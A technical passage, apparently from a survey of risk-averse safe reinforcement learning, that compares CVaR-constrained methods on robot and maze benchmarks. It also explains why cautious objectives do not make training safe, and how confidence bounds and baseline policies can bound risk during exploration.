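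In the simplest task, a small robot had to reach a goal near a hazardous area. Each step inside the area had a safety cost of 1, an episode lasted up to 1,000 steps, and the limit was 15. After training, 300 test runs gave these results:

| Limit applied to | Mean cost | CVaR of cost at α = 0.1 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.7 | 56.5 | 0.97 |
| Mean cost | 14.3 | 141.8 | 0.27 |
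| CVaR at α = 0.9 | 4.2 | 31.4 | 0.56 |
| CVaR at α = 0.5 | 1.8 | 17.9 | 0.19 |
| CVaR at α = 0.1 | 1.4 | 14.3 | −0.43 |

The agent with a limit on mean cost met that limit, but a tenth of its runs accounted for nearly all of the cost, and those runs were worse than the worst tenth without a limit. With the CVaR limit at α = 0.1, the robot kept well away from the hazard, and the average cost of its worst tenth of runs was below 15. The reward fell from 0.27 to −0.43, a modest loss given that random movement scored about −20.

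Each method had only three training runs, so chance may explain part of the difference. The agent with the limit on the mean had a CVaR of 15.9 at α = 0.9. A CVaR limit of 15 at that α should have changed its behaviour only slightly, yet the agent trained with this limit had less than a third of the mean cost and twice the reward. Yang and colleagues also found that lower values of α led to fewer violations during training, although an agent could get stuck inside the hazard early on.

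The safety critic in this version assumes that costs follow a normal distribution, so that

CVaR_α = mean + k × standard deviation,

where k depends only on α and is about 2.06 at α = 0.05. The formula is quick to compute but unreliable for rare disasters. Route B from the original example has a mean of 9.15 and a standard deviation of 22, so the formula gives about 55 at α = 0.05, while the true CVaR is 88. At α = 0.01 it gives 68, and the true value is 200. The further into the tail the designer looks, the more the formula underestimates the cost.

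In their 2022 follow-up, *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic*, Yang, Simão and colleagues replaced the normal distribution with learned quantiles. They compared both versions on two harder tasks, this time with ten training runs per method and a limit of 25. In PointGoal, the robot has to reach a goal between obstacles. In CarButton, a car-like robot has to press the right button and avoid moving obstacles. The CVaR columns give the average cost of the worst half of 1,000 test runs.

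| Method | PointGoal: reward | PointGoal: CVaR | CarButton: reward | CarButton: CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, no limit | 28.9 | 71.6 | 21.4 | 247.1 |
| PPO, limit on the mean | 17.8 | 30.1 | 0.5 | 35.1 |
| Quantile critic, α = 1 | 15.5 | 28.7 | 1.4 | 32.3 |
| Normal critic, α = 0.5 | 19.5 | 38.3 | 7.1 | 63.0 |
| Quantile critic, α = 0.5 | 9.2 | 22.6 | 0.6 | 20.1 |

The normal version broke its limit in both tasks. Its tail costs were even higher than those of PPO with an ordinary limit on the mean, so constraining the tail with a poor estimate of it was worse than constraining only the mean. The multiplier had become small early in training, apparently because the critic wrongly estimated that the policy was safe, and the agent then stopped becoming safer. The quantile version kept to the limit. Compared with the same method at α = 1, it earned 40 per cent less reward in PointGoal and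 less than half as much in CarButton, where no agent that kept to a limit earned much reward. Yang and colleagues plot the average cost throughout training and acknowledge that they can't ensure that training is safe.

A level of α = 0.5 is also a weak test of protection against rare disasters, since it averages over half of all runs.

Keswani and colleagues address the mistaken multiplier directly. Their method, SL-SAC, also learns quantiles, but it updates the multiplier κ using the CVaR of the costs in recent episodes rather than the critic's estimate. κ therefore responds to accidents that have happened, even if the critic's estimate missed them. The drawback is that few recent episodes fall in the tail. SL-SAC also adds noise when training the networks that estimate reward, to keep them from converging on the same poor estimate.

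SL-SAC had the lowest cost in seven of ten tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a standard set of benchmarks for constrained learning. In one of them, a four-legged robot must run without exceeding a speed limit, with a cost limit of 25. SL-SAC had both the lowest cost, 3.6, and the highest reward, 3,104. Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic had a cost of 10.6 and a reward of 2,846, and SAC with a limit on the mean had a cost of 13.7 and a reward of 1,707. Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic also limits CVaR, so SL-SAC's lead over it must come from SL-SAC's other changes.

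On HalfCheetah, a different robot, a CVaR limit added very little over a limit on the mean. Both CVaR methods had no violations and rewards of about 2,820. The limit on the mean gave a cost of 7.2, well within the limit of 25, and a reward of 2,777. Keswani and colleagues also plot costs during training, but as averages, which can hide rare high costs.

### Agents too cautious to reach the goal

In the merge, excess caution appeared only when the traffic changed, but it can also stop an agent from learning the task at all. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) shows this in a version of the guarded maze with a separate safety cost. The short path has a cost of 2 without a guard and 20 with one. The long path always has a cost of 4, and the limit is 5. If the guard appears in 10 per cent of episodes, the short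 path's mean cost is 3.8, which is within the limit, but its CVaR at α = 0.05 is 20. An agent with a CVaR limit should therefore take the long path.

Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic found the long path in only three of ten training runs, and in six of ten when the guard appeared 15 per cent of the time. In the other runs it got stuck and took neither path. McCarthy and colleagues suspect that it overestimated the cost of the long path early on and then avoided that path, so it never collected the data that would have corrected the estimate.

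Their method, ORAC, trains several critics and treats disagreement between them as a sign of ignorance. While collecting data, the agent assumes that rewards are somewhat higher and tail costs somewhat lower than the critics' average, with a larger adjustment where the critics disagree more. It then shifts its actions slightly towards what looks best under these assumptions, which draws it to places it knows little about. ORAC found the long path in eight of ten runs with the rarer guard and in all ten with the more frequent one. However, early agents tended to get stuck in a corner of the maze, so the researchers had placed a small bonus there to encourage exploration of the long path.

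In two Safety-Gymnasium tasks, the extra caution cost little reward. The limit was 10, and the CVaR figures are for α = 0.5.

| Method | PointGoal: reward | PointGoal: CVaR | PointButton: reward | PointButton: CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, limit on the mean | 35.1 | 25.4 | 14.6 | 29.4 |
| Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic | 33.8 | 8.7 | 14.2 | 11.9 |
| ORAC | 34.2 | 8.9 | 13.9 | 9.6 |

This comparison somewhat overstates CVaR's advantage, because the agent with a limit on the mean exceeded that limit, with mean costs of 15.5 and 19.7. Enforcing the limit better would have reduced its tail costs as well. At α = 0.25, both CVaR methods slightly exceeded the limit in PointButton.

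CityLearn, a simulated building, is closer to the problem of rare disasters. The agent has to keep the temperature comfortable and draw little electricity from the grid, and it can charge a battery in case of a power cut. With a CVaR limit of 720 at α = 0.05, ORAC had a tail cost of 703, compared with 861 for SAC with a limit on the mean, but its reward was lower, at −1,299 instead of −606. Its mean cost was also lower than SAC's, by about the same proportion as its tail cost. During power cuts, the share of time at the wrong temperature fell from 0.73 to 0.65, but the share of energy demand left unmet rose slightly, from 0.61 to 0.63. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from more heating and cooling in general, and less from preparing for power cuts.

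McCarthy and colleagues measured costs in separate evaluation runs during training and in tests afterwards. This matters more than usual for ORAC because the policy being evaluated isn't the one that collects the data. The curves therefore leave out the actions that the agent takes because it is unsure how dangerous they are. The paper states that ORAC does not guarantee safe exploration.

Caution had a more visible drawback in the experiments in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues, 2025). Optimized certainty equivalents are a family of risk measures that includes CVaR. The method's limit applies to the cost of single steps, pooled over all steps and runs, rather than to a run's total. Like long-run CVaR, this limit doesn't distinguish isolated violations from a long series in one run, but it lets the planner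 fix the threshold z from Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, change each step's reward accordingly, and solve the problem with any ordinary learning algorithm. The method then adjusts z and the multiplier and repeats.

With PPO as the learning algorithm, the trained agent had no violations in any of four navigation tasks:

| Task | Cost, PPO without a limit | Cost, CVaR limit | Reward, PPO without a limit | Reward, CVaR limit |
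|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button | 150.8 | 0 | 24.3 | 2.6 |
| Circle | 206.7 | 0 | 60.2 | 39.2 |
| Goal | 45.1 | 0 | 21.9 | 13.6 |
| Push | 38.5 | 0 | 0.9 | 2.4 |

In Button, the agent lost nearly 90 per cent of its reward, so it avoided violations largely by not doing the task. In Push, it earned more than before, perhaps because the obstacles that cause violations also get in the way of the task. The figures are averages over the last ten evaluation episodes, after 5 to 10 million training steps. An agent with no violations in ten episodes could still have one in up to a quarter of all episodes. Lee and colleagues ran no agent with a limit on the mean, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of CVaR from that of having a limit at all.

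### Fine-tuning language models

A language model can also have a tail of bad outputs, such as rare abusive or dangerous answers. In fine-tuning on human feedback, people usually compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to produce answers with a high average score. Training against the tail instead maximizes the average of the lowest scores.

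If the reward model always gives the same score to the same answer, an unrestricted language model could maximise both the mean and the tail average by giving the highest-scoring answer to every prompt. In practice, the two objectives diverge because one set of weights has to handle all prompts, and because designers usually penalise the model for moving far from its original behaviour. Suppose an update improves the answers to 95 per cent of prompts by one point and worsens the rest, which were already the worst, by ten. The update raises the mean by 0.45 but lowers the CVaR at α = 0.05 by ten, so it counts as an improvement under ordinary fine-tuning but not under tail training.

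The lowest scores may also come from prompts for which no answer scores well. The model can't improve much on these, just as an agent in the maze can't remove the guard, and they leave less of the tail for prompts where a better answer exists. *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure* instead applies a nested risk measure within each answer, so its pessimism compounds as it does in nested CVaR.

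In tail training, scoring a good answer too low does more harm than scoring a dangerous answer too high. Suppose people score 1,000 answers, and ten good ones receive the lowest possible score by accident or sabotage. This shifts the mean by at most 1 per cent of the scale. But the worst 5 per cent contains only 50 answers, and a fifth of them are now good answers that the model learns to avoid, so it could become evasive on harmless questions. If someone gives a dangerous answer a high score, ordinary fine-tuning reinforces it, but tail training leaves out high-scoring answers, so the model learns neither to give that answer nor to avoid it.

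Designers who distrust the feedback can apply CVaR to their uncertainty about the reward rather than to the answers. They train several reward models on different parts of the feedback and average only the lowest scores that each answer receives. Suppose five reward models give one answer scores of 9, 9, 9, 9 and 1, and another answer 7 from each. The first has the higher mean, 7.4 against 7. At α = 0.4, which averages the two lowest scores, the first gets 5 and the second still gets 7. Training then favors the second answer, on which all five reward models agree. This helps only if the corrupted feedback distorts some of the reward models but not all.

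## Why a cautious objective does not make learning safe

Most of these experiments scored policies after training. During training an agent runs many other policies, and if it learns on a real machine, any of them can do damage. Safety during learning requires a certificate for each policy before the agent runs it, meaning a proof, or a bound with a stated confidence, that the policy meets the safety requirement. A worst-case or CVaR objective does not supply such certificates. The argument has four premises:

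1. The objective ranks policies by their true cost distributions.
2. A learner does not know these distributions, so it ranks policies by estimates.
3. Without outside knowledge, estimating the tail requires samples from the tail, which means bad outcomes.
4. Until it has enough of these samples, the learner picks policies on incomplete estimates, which are often too optimistic.

A learner can therefore run a dangerous policy without a certificate, even if it later finds the policy with the lowest possible CVaR.

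### From true risks to estimated ones

Inaccurate probability estimates can lead a driver to choose the wrong road, as when B looked better than it is because a hundred trips passed without a cost of 200. Convergence theorems guarantee that the estimates will eventually become accurate, but they assume a lot of exploration. *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning* (Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2023) points out that many standard methods rely on the agent choosing every available action in every state infinitely often. An agent learning to fly a real helicopter would therefore have to take every action that crashes it.

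García and Fernández found that most methods that change the objective keep visiting risky situations until they have approximated the new objective correctly. For example, Geibel and Wysotzki's method has to reach error states, such as a crash or bankruptcy, repeatedly to learn the probability of ending in one. If its estimates start at zero and its learning rate is 0.1, an action that always causes a crash would have an estimated crash probability of only 0.41 after five crashes.

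Outside knowledge can replace some of these bad experiences. Amodei and colleagues ask whether someone who wants to learn about tigers should buy a tiger or a book about tigers. An agent can also learn from close calls if the designer knows what leads to an accident. In *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026), a robot trained under a CVaR limit gets warning signals before it collides with anything, which encourage it to keep a margin. The designer, not the CVaR limit, provides these signals. The method also verifies the policy in a separate step after training, and only that step accounts explicitly for uncertainty. García and Fernández conclude that without outside knowledge, an agent in a high-risk environment can't completely avoid undesirable situations.

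The objective does not influence the first policy. As *SHAPO* (2026) notes, typical deep reinforcement learning methods start from a random policy and improve it step by step. Later policies often rely on optimistic estimates, sometimes by design. Q̂-learning starts with low cost estimates, and many algorithms with good regret bounds add a bonus for actions they have rarely tried. R-max gives unknown states the highest possible value, so the agent seeks them out. Amodei and colleagues warn that exploring with a coherent plan over many steps could do more harm than taking random actions.

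Choosing the policy with the best test record makes the risk estimate still more optimistic. Suppose ten policies each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on any run, and the learner tests each 1,000 times. Each policy has a 37 per cent chance of a clean record, so the chance that at least one policy has a clean record is 99 per cent. The learner then prefers a policy with an estimated failure probability of zero, although it is no safer than the others.

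### One failure in 10,000 runs

Suppose another road, F, costs 8 on almost every trip, but one trip in 10,000 ends in a fatal collision with a cost of 100,000. F's mean cost is 18 and its CVaR at α = 0.05 is 208. Route A always costs 10, so a driver who knows these numbers takes A under any of the three objectives.

A driver who does not know them tries F 1,000 times. The chance of seeing no collision is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.90.

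| Collisions in 1,000 trips | Probability | Estimated mean | Estimated CVaR at α = 0.05 | Estimated worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.905 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| One | 0.090 | 108 | 2,008 | 100,000 |
| Two or more | 0.005 | 208 or more | 4,008 or more | 100,000 |
| True value | | 18 | 208 | 100,000 |

While a driver has had no collisions, all three estimates are 8, so a cautious driver keeps taking F just as a risk-neutral driver would. Lowering α makes no difference, because the average of any fraction of identical costs is the same. Caution changes the driver's choice only after the first collision, when the estimated CVaR jumps to about ten times its true value of 208. The estimate is correct on average over many drivers, but no single driver with 1,000 trips gets one close to 208.

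To be 95 per cent confident that collisions happen on at most one trip in 10,000, the driver needs about 30,000 trips without a collision, or 82 years of daily trips. This is the n that solves 0.9999ⁿ = 0.05, where 0.9999ⁿ is the chance of n collision-free trips at that rate. If F really has that collision rate, the test has a 95 per cent chance of including a collision. If F is ten times safer, the chance is still 26 per cent. After one collision, the driver would need about 47,000 trips in total, with no second collision, to reach the same conclusion.

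This test also certifies only one fixed policy. If the learner changes its policy a hundred times and tests each version separately, it needs 3 million clean runs. An assumption about how similar policies behave could reduce this number, but that assumption would have to come from outside the test. Each policy must also complete 30,000 runs before it is certified, so the test doesn't help if those runs also had to be safe.

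### Confidence bounds for CVaR

A learner could rank policies by an upper confidence bound on CVaR instead of by an estimate of it. Brown (2007), in *Large deviations bounds for estimating conditional value-at-risk*, proved bounds on the error of the usual estimate, and Thomas and Learned-Miller (2019), in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk*, derived new ones.

Thomas and Learned-Miller's upper bound starts from the observed distribution of costs in n independent runs of one policy. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true proportion of runs at or below any given cost is lower than the observed proportion by at most

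ε = √( ln(1/δ) / 2n ).

The method then assumes the worst distribution that fits. It moves a probability of ε from the lowest-cost runs to b, the highest possible cost. The CVaR of this altered distribution is the upper bound.

After 1,000 clean trips on F, with δ = 0.05, ε is 0.039. The altered distribution therefore has a 3.9 per cent chance of a cost of 100,000, and the bound on CVaR at α = 0.05 is about 77,400. A driver who relies on this bound stays on A, which is the right choice, but the bound would be just as high if collisions on F were impossible. After 30,000 clean trips, the bound is still about 14,100.

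A cruder method gives a tighter bound on this record. The driver assumes that any trip costing more than the highest cost seen so far costs b, and uses the clean record to put an upper bound on the probability of such a trip. After 30,000 clean trips, the resulting bound is about 208. The general bound is looser here because it has to hold at every cost level at once.

Brown's upper bound requires continuous costs and a known minimum as well as a known maximum. Its margin scales with 1/√α, whereas the margin in Thomas and Learned-Miller's bound scales with 1/α. At α = 0.05, these factors are about 4.5 and 20. But Thomas and Learned-Miller found their upper bound significantly tighter in most of their experiments.

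*Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk* originally stated that its upper bound does not depend on the maximum cost. Thomas (2020) corrects this in the paper's errata: the bound requires the maximum but not the minimum. This matters for safety because no amount of data can replace a known maximum. Suppose an unseen accident has a probability of one in a million and a cost of M. A thousand trips will almost certainly not include it, yet it adds M/50,000 to the CVaR at α = 0.05, an amount that can be arbitrarily large if M has no limit.

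The maximum cost is usually easy to state in benchmarks, since the designer chooses the costs, but harder to state for injuries or legal claims. Bhat and Prashanth (2019), in *Concentration of risk measures*, give bounds that also cover costs with no maximum. These bounds require other assumptions about the distribution, and a sample with no disasters can hardly confirm how disasters are distributed.

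### Small regret, early disasters

If total regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes, the average regret per episode tends towards zero, even if the learner ran the worst possible policy in each of the first 1,000 episodes.

On road F, each trip has a CVaR 198 higher than a trip on A. A driver who takes F for the first 1,000 trips and A from then on has a total regret of 198,000. Over 10 million trips this averages only about 0.02 per trip, but the driver still had a 9.5 per cent chance of a fatal collision, which the later trips do not reduce. Regret bounds suit losses that later good results can offset, such as lost money, but not irreversible losses such as a destroyed machine.

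### Measuring the cost of training

When OpenAI announced *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated robot tasks, it called for algorithms that are safe even while learning. In the accompanying paper, *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019) proposed a way to measure progress towards this. A robot has to reach goals, press buttons or push a box while avoiding dangers such as fragile objects and moving obstacles, whose layout changes at random in every episode. Each episode lasts 1,000 steps, of which at most 25 should be unsafe on average.

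Ray and colleagues report the final policy's reward and cost, along with the cost rate, which is the total cost during training divided by the number of steps. The table shows averages over 18 tasks, with three training runs per task, as fractions of the result for PPO without a limit. TRPO is an older relative of PPO.

| Method | Final reward | Final cost above the limit | Cost rate over training |
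|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no limit | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| PPO with a multiplier | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO with a multiplier | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| Constrained Policy Optimization | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

By the end of training, the two methods with a multiplier had nearly met the limit. Over all of training, however, they took about a quarter as many unsafe steps as PPO without a limit. The cost rate counts every unsafe step, including those the limit allows, so it does not measure how often the methods exceeded the limit. An agent that stayed exactly at the limit would have a cost rate of 0.025 and take 250,000 unsafe steps in a training run of 10 million steps.

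Constrained Policy Optimization recomputes its penalty at every update to enforce the limit throughout training, yet it incurred far more cost than the multiplier methods, during training and at the end. Ray and colleagues attribute this to approximation errors. The algorithm limited the estimated costs, but the true costs were higher.

All these methods limited the mean cost, so the experiment does not test CVaR directly. But a multiplier responds to a CVaR limit in the same way, rising only after the measured or estimated cost is too high. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, say that methods of this kind eventually produce a safe policy but have no guarantees during training. Ray and colleagues also note that standard methods that don't store past experience must keep having unsafe experiences to learn about them.

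Ray and colleagues acknowledge that the cost rate can hide a bad start if training is long, because it averages over the whole run. Suppose an agent trains for 10,000 episodes. In the first 200 it is in danger at every step, at a cost of 1,000 per episode, and afterwards its cost is 5 per episode. The average is 24.9, just within the limit of 25.

*CRAX* (2026), a newer benchmark, measures how far the cost exceeds the limit during training, so episodes under the limit don't offset those over it. P3O, a variant of PPO with a penalty for exceeding the limit, learned faster than both multiplier methods on five of eight tasks, but it also exceeded the limit by the most on seven of the eight. On one of those seven, in which a humanoid robot has to respect a speed limit, its average excess was larger than the cost limit itself.

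The timing of violations fits the argument about incomplete estimates. *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports far fewer violations in the later stages of training. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) separates the cost of collecting data from the cost of the policy under test. The two can differ when an agent explores with a policy that takes more risks than the one it is learning. The paper's method, COX-Q, kept the data-collection cost near the limit, especially in the middle and late phases. Other methods, which explored optimistically without this control, had higher data-collection costs on at least one task, which an evaluation of only the learned policy would have missed.

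Most of these measures still average over runs. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* considers learning safe if every policy the agent executes has a mean cost within the limit, and states that an individual run may exceed it. With a limit of 20, road F would qualify on every trip, since its mean cost is 18. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, therefore also check the average cost of the worst 10 per cent of episodes to find policies that meet the limit on average but exceed it in this tail. *SHAPO* lists two separate aims for safe exploration, which are to keep the total cost of training low and to avoid policies with rare runs of very high cost.

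### Training in a simulator

Failures in a simulator harm nobody, thirty thousand simulated trips may take only minutes, and the designer can make rare dangers more frequent, as CeSoR does. Mitta and colleagues accept that guarantees for the learned policy are enough when it can be trained in accurate simulations. Simulation is a good way to sample the tail, but it makes safety depend on the simulator's accuracy.

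Small errors in a simulator can cause large errors in CVaR. Suppose that at each step, the simulated probability of any event differs from the real one by at most one in 10,000. Over 100 steps, the probability of an accident can then differ by up to 1 percentage point. CVaR divides this by α, so at α = 0.05 the simulated CVaR can be wrong by up to 20 per cent of the maximum cost. More simulated runs only give a more precise estimate of the simulator's own CVaR, so they don't reduce this error.

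A low α gives some protection against accidents that the simulator produces too rarely, but none against accidents it omits. To check the simulated rate of a rare accident, engineers need either a physical argument or real records, and for a rate of one in 10,000, the records must again cover tens of thousands of real runs. García and Fernández warn that errors in a learned model can have fatal consequences in physical systems. Ray and colleagues expected simulators to be inadequate mainly for human interaction and very complex systems, and predicted that more training would therefore move to the real world.

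### Learning only from recorded data

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from records of earlier behaviour, such as the trips of human drivers, and takes no exploratory actions. *Risk-Averse Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) introduced O-RAAC, an offline method for CVaR. It learns the distribution of future cost and chooses actions with a low CVaR, but considers only actions similar to those in the records. To illustrate the risk-averse learner without the offline restriction, the paper trains a simulated car for CVaR at α = 0.1. The car moves along a line and risks a penalty if it exceeds a speed limit.

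*Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* (2025) says that only a few works have addressed risk-averse learning from records. O-RAAC was the first. CODAC builds on a method that lowers the estimated value of actions missing from the records. A third approach learns a model of the environment and optimises a nested risk measure in it, but the model's errors can compound from step to step.

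Both kinds of restriction keep the agent close to what the records cover, but they provide no information about how dangerous an unrecorded action is. Even for recorded actions, the data include few examples of rare accidents. A careful operator's records contain few accidents, and collecting more examples would require more accidents to happen. García and Fernández raise a similar problem for learning from a teacher's demonstrations, where it is unclear what the agent should do in a state that no demonstration covers.

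Records can also help to evaluate a new policy before anyone runs it, which is called off-policy evaluation. The evaluator weights each recorded run by

w = π(a₀ | s₀)/μ(a₀ | s₀) × π(a₁ | s₁)/μ(a₁ | s₁) × …

where π is the new policy and μ is the one that produced the records. Runs that the new policy would make more likely get more weight. Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula then gives the new policy's CVaR as the minimum over z of

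z + (1/α) · E[ w · max(C − z, 0) ],

with the mean taken over the recorded runs. A confidence bound on this quantity would be a certificate of the right kind, because it comes before the first run of the new policy.

However, the formula works only if μ sometimes took each action that π would take. Even then, the usable data can shrink quickly. Suppose a run involves ten decisions, the old policy chose between two actions at random each time, and the new policy always takes the first. Only one recorded run in 1,024 matches the new policy, and it gets a weight of 1,024. If the new policy fails in one run out of 10,000, the evaluator needs about 10 million recorded runs to expect one failure among those that match. The maximum weighted cost, which the confidence bounds depend on, is also 1,024 times as high. Off-policy bounds on tail risk are therefore most useful for small changes to a policy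 that has run many times.

Tests of offline learning with ordinary cost limits show that the gap matters in practice. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared several methods under a cost limit of 20. Only the paper's own method, PLS, met the limit on every task. But after learning offline from records, PLS also tries out different settings of the policy in the real task and adjusts them according to the results.

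### Treating the unknown as the worst case

A learner could instead assume that every untested policy has the highest possible cost and run a policy only if its upper confidence bound is within the limit. With a correct maximum and valid bounds, this avoids the optimism that leads other learners to run dangerous policies. But an untested policy's bound starts at the maximum, and without outside knowledge the learner can lower it only by running the policy, which the rule forbids. A driver who begins on road A would never try another road, even one that always costs 5.

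*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) points out that learners that search only among policies already known to be safe can miss the best policy if nothing makes them extend that set. Optimism about the unknown makes a learner explore, but sends it towards untested dangers.

If the requirement is a limit on probability, the driver can learn about an unknown road slowly by taking it at random. Suppose road A is certain to be safe and the chance of a collision on each trip must be at most one in 10,000. The driver can take the unknown road at random on one trip in 10,000, because even a certain collision there would stay within the limit. Each trip there without a collision lowers the upper bound on that road's collision rate a little, so the driver can take it slightly more often. With 95 per cent bounds, it takes about 300,000 trips in total to collect the 30,000 collision-free trips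 on the unknown road that justify taking it every time. The true number is higher, because the bounds have to hold at every stage, not just at the end.

The limit holds on each trip only until the driver picks a road at random. If that is the unknown road, the driver has no protection. A worst-case objective therefore rules out the scheme, because the worst outcome of the random pick is a collision. The scheme also works only because the driver knew from the start that road A was safe, and no trip on the other road could have shown this.

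## What it takes to guarantee safety during learning

The driver who tried an unknown road on one trip in 10,000 already knew that another road was safe. Without some prior knowledge of this kind, no learning method can guarantee safety, whatever its objective.

### Why experience is not enough

Suppose an agent has to choose between two untried actions, one of which leads to high reward forever and the other to disaster. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. An agent that can't tell the actions apart takes the first with some probability p. The probability of disaster is then p if the first action is fatal and 1 − p if the second is. One of these is at least a half, so no learner can guarantee a probability of disaster below a half. Minimising CVaR or the worst case doesn't help,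 because both actions look the same. If the agent can also stay where it is, it can survive by trying neither, but then it never gets the reward.

Plaut and colleagues sort existing theory by how it avoids this problem. Most of it assumes that the agent can recover from any error, for example because someone resets it after each episode. Other work gives the agent prior knowledge, such as a safe policy, or lets it ask for help. Some results implicitly assume recovery by comparing the agent only with the best it could do from the states it has reached. By that measure, an agent that has wrecked its vehicle makes no further errors, because no action could change the outcome.

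### Keeping a way back

*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) defines safety as the ability to return home. For example, an exploration policy is safe at level 0.99 if, when the agent is recalled at a random time, some return policy brings it home with probability at least 0.99. This probability accounts for both chance and the agent's uncertainty about the world, represented as a belief over possible transition probabilities.

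The agent must use the same policy to return in every possible world, because it doesn't know which one it is in. If one of two tracks leads home and the other ends in a swamp, an agent that can't tell them apart is not safe, even though a way back certainly exists.

Averaging the possible worlds into a single model isn't enough either. Suppose a rover can leave a crater only by a ramp that is either always passable or never passable, with equal probability. In the average model, each attempt succeeds with probability 0.5, so a rover that keeps trying gets out eventually, but its real probability of ever getting out is only 0.5.

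Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether any policy meets a given safety level is NP-hard, so they use a stricter test that a planner can compute efficiently. The test uses the average model and subtracts a penalty for each uncertain action, equal to the expected amount by which the true transition probabilities fall short of their averages. For the ramp, the penalty is 0.25 for getting out plus 0.25 for staying in. The lower bound v on the chance of escape then satisfies v = 0.5 + 0.5v − 0.5, so v = 0. The rover correctly stays out of the crater at a safety level of 0.8, but it would also stay out at 0.4, even though the true chance of escape, 0.5, meets that level.

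The method handled grid worlds of up to 50 by 100 cells, and the experiments included exploring Martian terrain. To explore, the agent has to learn about some actions before trying them, so its belief must link different places. For example, a rover that believes similar slopes behave alike can learn something about a steep slope from a gentler one. The safety guarantee therefore depends on how accurate this belief is.

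*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) also requires the agent to have a way back, and the agent tries only actions it already knows to be safe in the current state. The paper criticises worst-case objectives for minimising risk without making safety a hard constraint.

### A baseline policy with room to spare

A known safe policy, called the baseline, lets an agent explore if the policy's cost is below the limit. The gap between the cost and the limit is called the slack. *DOPE* (Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, 2021) assumes that the learner knows both the baseline policy and its mean safety cost. The limit in *DOPE* applies to the mean cost of an episode.

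DOPE begins by running only the baseline. It then plans each episode with cost estimates that include a margin for uncertainty, which is large for actions it has rarely tried. If the confidence intervals hold, any policy that meets the limit under these inflated costs also meets it under the true costs. To keep this caution from stopping exploration, DOPE is optimistic about everything else, giving a bonus to rarely tried actions and planning with the most favourable transition probabilities that fit the data.

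With probability at least 1 − 5δ, every policy that DOPE runs has a mean cost within the limit. The number of episodes in which it runs only the baseline is of the order of

S²AH⁴ / (slack)²,

where S, A and H are the numbers of states, actions and steps, and constants and logarithms are left out. Halving the slack multiplies this number by four and doubles the bound on regret.

In one test, a device streams media and may use a fast connection for at most five of ten steps on average. The baseline uses it for one step on average, so the slack is 4. With 21 states and two actions, the expression above comes to about 550,000 episodes, which is a lot for such a small problem. DOPE stayed within the limit. So did an earlier method that is cautious about costs but less optimistic about the model, though it kept returning to the baseline for much longer. A method without the inflated costs learned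 fastest but broke the limit.

*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, October 2026) extended this approach to tasks with several objectives, such as speed and energy use. A policy's shortfall on an objective is its distance from the best value that any safe policy can reach on that objective. The designer gives each objective a weight, and the algorithm, CSTRL, minimises a smoothed version of the largest weighted shortfall. The best values are unknown too, so CSTRL runs an extra policy for each objective to estimate them, and those policies must also be safe.

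Before each episode, CSTRL computes a candidate policy and an upper bound U on its mean cost. If U exceeds the limit d, it runs the baseline, whose mean cost is b, with probability

(U − d) / (U − b)

and the candidate otherwise. The mean over this random choice is then at most d. With high probability, the limit holds in every episode and for the final policy, whose distance from the optimum shrinks in proportion to 1/√T over T episodes. A second version explores once without any weights and can then compute a safe policy for whatever weights the designer chooses later.

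Li and colleagues call this zero constraint violation, but the guarantee covers the mean cost over the random choice of policy, not the cost of the candidate itself. Suppose an episode has 100 steps that each cost between 0 and 1, the limit is 20 and the baseline costs 10. In the first episode the candidate acts completely at random, so U is 100. CSTRL runs the baseline with probability 8/9 and the candidate with probability 1/9. The mean cost is at most 20, but if the candidate is chosen, an untrained policy controls the whole episode and may incur a cost of 100.

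They also consider learners with less prior knowledge. If the learner knows the safe policy but not its cost, it first runs that policy until it has measured the slack. In the example, with a million episodes and 95 per cent confidence, this takes at most about 14,600 episodes. If the learner knows only that some safe policy exists, it has to search for one and may break the limit while searching. The total violation is then at most the largest possible violation per episode times the length of the search. This bound doesn't grow with further training, but it no longer rules out a severe violation early in training.

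### Limiting the tail instead of the mean

The random choice between baseline and candidate can also protect the tail. In the same example, suppose the baseline always costs exactly 10 and the designer wants the CVaR at α = 0.05 to be at most 20. If the learner runs the untested policy with probability p, and that policy might always cost 100, the CVaR is

(100p + 10(0.05 − p)) / 0.05.

This is at most 20 if p is at most 1/180. The limit on the mean allows p to be as high as 1/9, so the tail limit makes exploration 20 times rarer.

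Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula extends this to methods such as DOPE. Since CVaR is a minimum over budgets z, any fixed z gives an upper bound on it. The CVaR is therefore at most d whenever

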